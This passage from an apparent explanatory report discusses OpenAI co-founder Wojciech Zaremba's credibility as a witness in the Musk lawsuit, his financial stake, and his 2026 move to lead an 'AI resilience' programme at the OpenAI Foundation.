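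Still, by signing he endorsed OpenAI's version of events, and what he says about the company's early years should be read with that in mind. He probably also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Achiam, who worked there for fewer years, told the court that his own stake was worth more than $50 million. Zaremba's stake, if he has one, is not public. But the post does not cover his recruitment or Facebook's offer, and he had already described both years before Musk sued.

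Zaremba now works for the OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the centre of the case. He left frontier research in March 2026 to run "AI resilience" there, according to an interview by the journalist Alex Heath that Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Heath credits him with starting the team that shapes the personality of OpenAI's models and with early work on what became its reasoning models, and calls him one of the company's least-known co-founders.

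The non-profit that Zaremba joined in 2015 is now called the OpenAI Foundation. In June 2026 he set out its plans for the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Heath (2026) put the programme's budget at $25 billion in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and reported that Zaremba was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guide to spending it.
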